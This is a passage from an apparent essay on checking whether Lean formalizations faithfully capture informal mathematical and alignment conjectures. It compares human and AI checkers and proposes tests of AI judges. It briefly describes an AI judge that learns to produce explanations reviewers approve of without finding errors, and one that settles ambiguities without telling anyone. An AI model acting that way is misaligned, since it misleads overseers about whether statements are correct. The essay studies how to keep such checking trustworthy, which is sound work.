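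Logicians have two exact concepts that might match this informal one. An argument is *derivable* if a standard list of rules leads from its premises to its conclusion. It is *free of counterexamples* if no structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, where a structure is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the predicates and names. Kreisel's argument has three steps:

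1. If an argument is derivable, it is informally valid, because each rule clearly preserves truth. One of the rules, for instance, leads from "*A* and *B*" to "*A*".
2. If an argument is informally valid, it is free of counterexamples, because a structure with true premises and a false conclusion would be a case where the conclusion doesn't follow.
3. If an argument is free of counterexamples, it is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

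Every derivable argument is therefore informally valid, every informally valid argument is free of counterexamples, and every argument free of counterexamples is derivable, so the three concepts cover the same arguments.

It was not obvious that looking at structures is enough. A structure's objects form a set, but the collection of all sets is too big to be a set, so an argument might have no counterexample among structures and still fail for the universe of all sets. The completeness theorem rules this out, because any argument with no counterexample among structures is derivable, and the rules of derivation also preserve truth in the universe of all sets.

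Only step 3 is a mathematical theorem. Logicians can also prove a formal soundness theorem, which says that derivable arguments have no counterexamples, but it isn't about the informal notion and so can't replace step 1. Some people also reject step 1. The standard rules allow anyone to derive anything from a contradiction, and a logician who thinks premises must be relevant to the conclusion will deny that such arguments are valid. A Lean proof that derives its conclusion from contradictory hypotheses is such an argument.

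Kreisel's squeezing argument also depends on a completeness theorem. Second-order logic, where "every" can range over sets of objects as well as objects, has no such theorem for its standard interpretation, so the argument doesn't carry over.

A formalizer could try to squeeze a conjecture between two formal statements, one that clearly implies the informal claim and one that the informal claim clearly implies. A proof that the weaker statement implies the stronger one would then show that all three are true or false together. Judging an implication in one direction is often easier than judging an exact match, because the formalizer can choose a statement that is obviously strong enough or obviously weak enough.

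It is often enough to prove a stronger formal statement or disprove a weaker one. If a prover proves the stronger statement, the informal claim is true on every reading that the statement implies. This is roughly what happened with Erdős Problem 728, where the final theorem satisfied both conditions that people had proposed for excluding the trivial solutions. Similarly, disproving the weaker conjecture in Problem 26 also disproved Erdős's own.

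The method fails for Problem 741 because the readings of "density" don't run from weaker to stronger. Its failure for the invented conjecture about shutdown is more informative. The version for *some* environment is true and the version for *every* environment is false, so no proof can derive the second from the first. Whether the informal claim is true depends on how wide a range of environments its author meant.

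### Comparing the possible checkers

If the chain has to end in a judgment, the practical question is whose judgment to use.

| Checker | Best at | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person who posed the question | Choosing between readings | Lean's conventions, and details they never settled |
| An expert on the subject | Unstated conditions and known special cases | Lean's conventions |
| A Lean expert | Differences between the written problem and the code | Conditions that the written problem leaves out |
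| Several independent formalizers | Individual slips | Errors in a source they all used |
| An AI that predicts what people mean | Reading large amounts of code and text | Errors that similar models share |

The person who posed the question has an authority over its intended meaning that the others lack. When Ben Green explained that Problem 57 on his list was about complex values, mathematicians had no reason to argue. But this authority doesn't extend to the meaning of the Lean code, which somebody else may have to work out. It also doesn't help when the person never chose between two readings. Jacob Hilton's answer about the 99% condition in ARC's conjecture was reasonable for a researcher, but a formalizer still has to write down one of the two versions.

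Adding more formalizers does little to catch conditions missing from the source. Suppose that each formalizer makes an error in 10% of statements, and that the source omits an essential condition in 3%. Two formalizers working independently will both make errors in only about 1% of statements, and usually different ones, so trying to prove their versions equivalent will reveal most of the formalizers' errors. But both will probably copy the source's omission, and so will a third and a fourth. At that point, one subject expert who might notice the missing condition is more useful than another ten formalizers.

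These figures are made up, but they suggest a sensible division of labor. A Lean expert compares the code with the text, a subject expert looks for what the text omits, and the person who posed the question chooses between any remaining readings. This is harder to arrange in alignment theory, where very few people fill two of these roles and the person who posed the question may not have decided which reading they meant.

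An AI that predicts what people mean could combine several of the roles, since it may know Lean, the subject and the author's other papers. But it may also settle an ambiguity without telling anyone. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) classifies the risks of letting language models interpret open-textured terms, such as "hate speech" in content moderation or "qualified" in hiring. "Density" is less open to interpretation, but it can still mean upper or lower density. If an AI judge approves a statement about upper density without mentioning the other reading, readers can't tell that a choice was made. A better judge would list the plausible readings and say whether the answer depends on which one is used.

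### A checker without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Scott Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar recommend more work on systems built without models of human thinking or preferences, partly because people can check the output of such systems more independently. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a city and the design looks good to human reviewers. If the AI knows nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good, but if the AI has a detailed model of people, the design may look good because the AI has learned what reviewers approve of.

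An AI judge that explains why a formal statement is faithful could get better at writing convincing explanations without getting better at spotting errors. A checker without a model of people could not tailor its output to them, but it could still search the Lean code for contradictions, trivial proofs and counterexamples, and support each finding with a proof that Lean can check.

The checker could not determine which reading someone intended. The misformalized Goldbach statement about differences of primes would pass, because it is a reasonable conjecture in its own right. Giving the checker the original wording would help only if it could interpret English, which already requires some model of how people use words.

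Such a checker could prefer the reading hardest to prove, because people seldom pose trivial problems on purpose. This rule would have rejected the first version of Problem 728. But Erdős may have posed the easy version of Problem 124 deliberately, because he thought it was hard. The rule is itself a very simple model of how people choose problems, and it can pick the wrong reading when they misjudge how hard a problem is.

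The checker is still worth having alongside other methods. Given ten candidate formalizations of a vague alignment conjecture, it could discard the contradictory and trivial ones, group the rest by equivalence, and report which have different answers, leaving people a short list to choose from. Its errors would also have little to do with what people find persuasive, so it would be a good check on an AI judge that does model people.

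### Whether AI judges could replace human ones

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes a rule: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda sees this as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long to read, but admits that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

This advice works well for theorems with short statements, but less well when the definitions run to 10,000 lines, as they do for the Hodge conjecture. Miranda also tentatively expects the human role to last. Machines may or may not learn to ask the right question. If they can't, Miranda suspects it will be because they aren't human, since knowing what a person wants "may be inseparable from being one".

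That last suggestion is hard to accept for mathematical statements. Bloom didn't need to share Erdős's wants to make good guesses about what Erdős meant. Bloom used the papers, the neighboring results, and a sense of which questions number theorists find interesting. An AI can use the same evidence, and we can test how well it does so.

The best case for AI judges starts from the regress argument, which shows that the chain must end in a judgment but not that the judgment must be human. Human judges also make mistakes, and careful readers approved faulty statements in *LEAN-GAP* and in the work on natural latents. An AI judge therefore only has to match careful experts, who will often be too few or too busy to read everything. It can learn from their corrections, including the 291 repairs in Formal Conjectures, and can read 5,000 lines of group theory without getting tired.

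Bastounis and colleagues provide some evidence for this case, although they mostly warn about AI. They asked GPT-6 Astra about the two steps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof where the Lean code departs from the paper. It found both mismatches, taking a little over three minutes for each, and few people could have done the same work in an afternoon. Because they had told it which steps to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, the exercise doesn't show how often it would find such errors unprompted or raise false alarms.

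In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and that other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized. A Lean user, Jack McCarthy, looked through those statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user reported that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are forum comments about two of the 26 books, and the models are more than half a year old, but AI judges that approve a whole book of faulty statements are far from matching experts. More systematic tests of AI judges also found error rates too high for unsupervised use.

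The philosophers Tanswell and Berg go further and argue that even if such tools became arbitrarily more reliable, mathematicians could not be confident that they would keep working as expected. This worry is reasonable when a judge is applied to a new kind of mathematics, where its past record may be a poor guide. But it would be odd to ignore a long record of success altogether, and mathematicians also trust human referees largely on their record.

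A fair test would compare an AI judge with the people who posed the questions. Researchers could collect new problems and have the AI record which reading it thinks each author intended before they ask the authors. They could also plant known errors in formal statements. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of errors, they would need it to catch every error in about 300 faulty statements. The 291 repairs would almost be enough, but they are public, so a new model may have seen the answers in training.

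Passing this test would justify using the judge without a person reading every statement. The judge would still depend on human judgment, because it has to match the authors' answers and the experts' labels. But one expert's afternoon of labeling could then serve for thousands of statements.

Tests of this kind can't cover a question whose author hasn't decided what it means, because the judge has no answer to predict. Someone has to decide, for example, which environments a claim about shutdown should cover, or whether an agent may ask for its own shutdown. An AI could make that choice sensibly, but if the theorem is meant to reassure people about AI systems, those people have an obvious reason to make the choice themselves, or at least to know that an AI made it.
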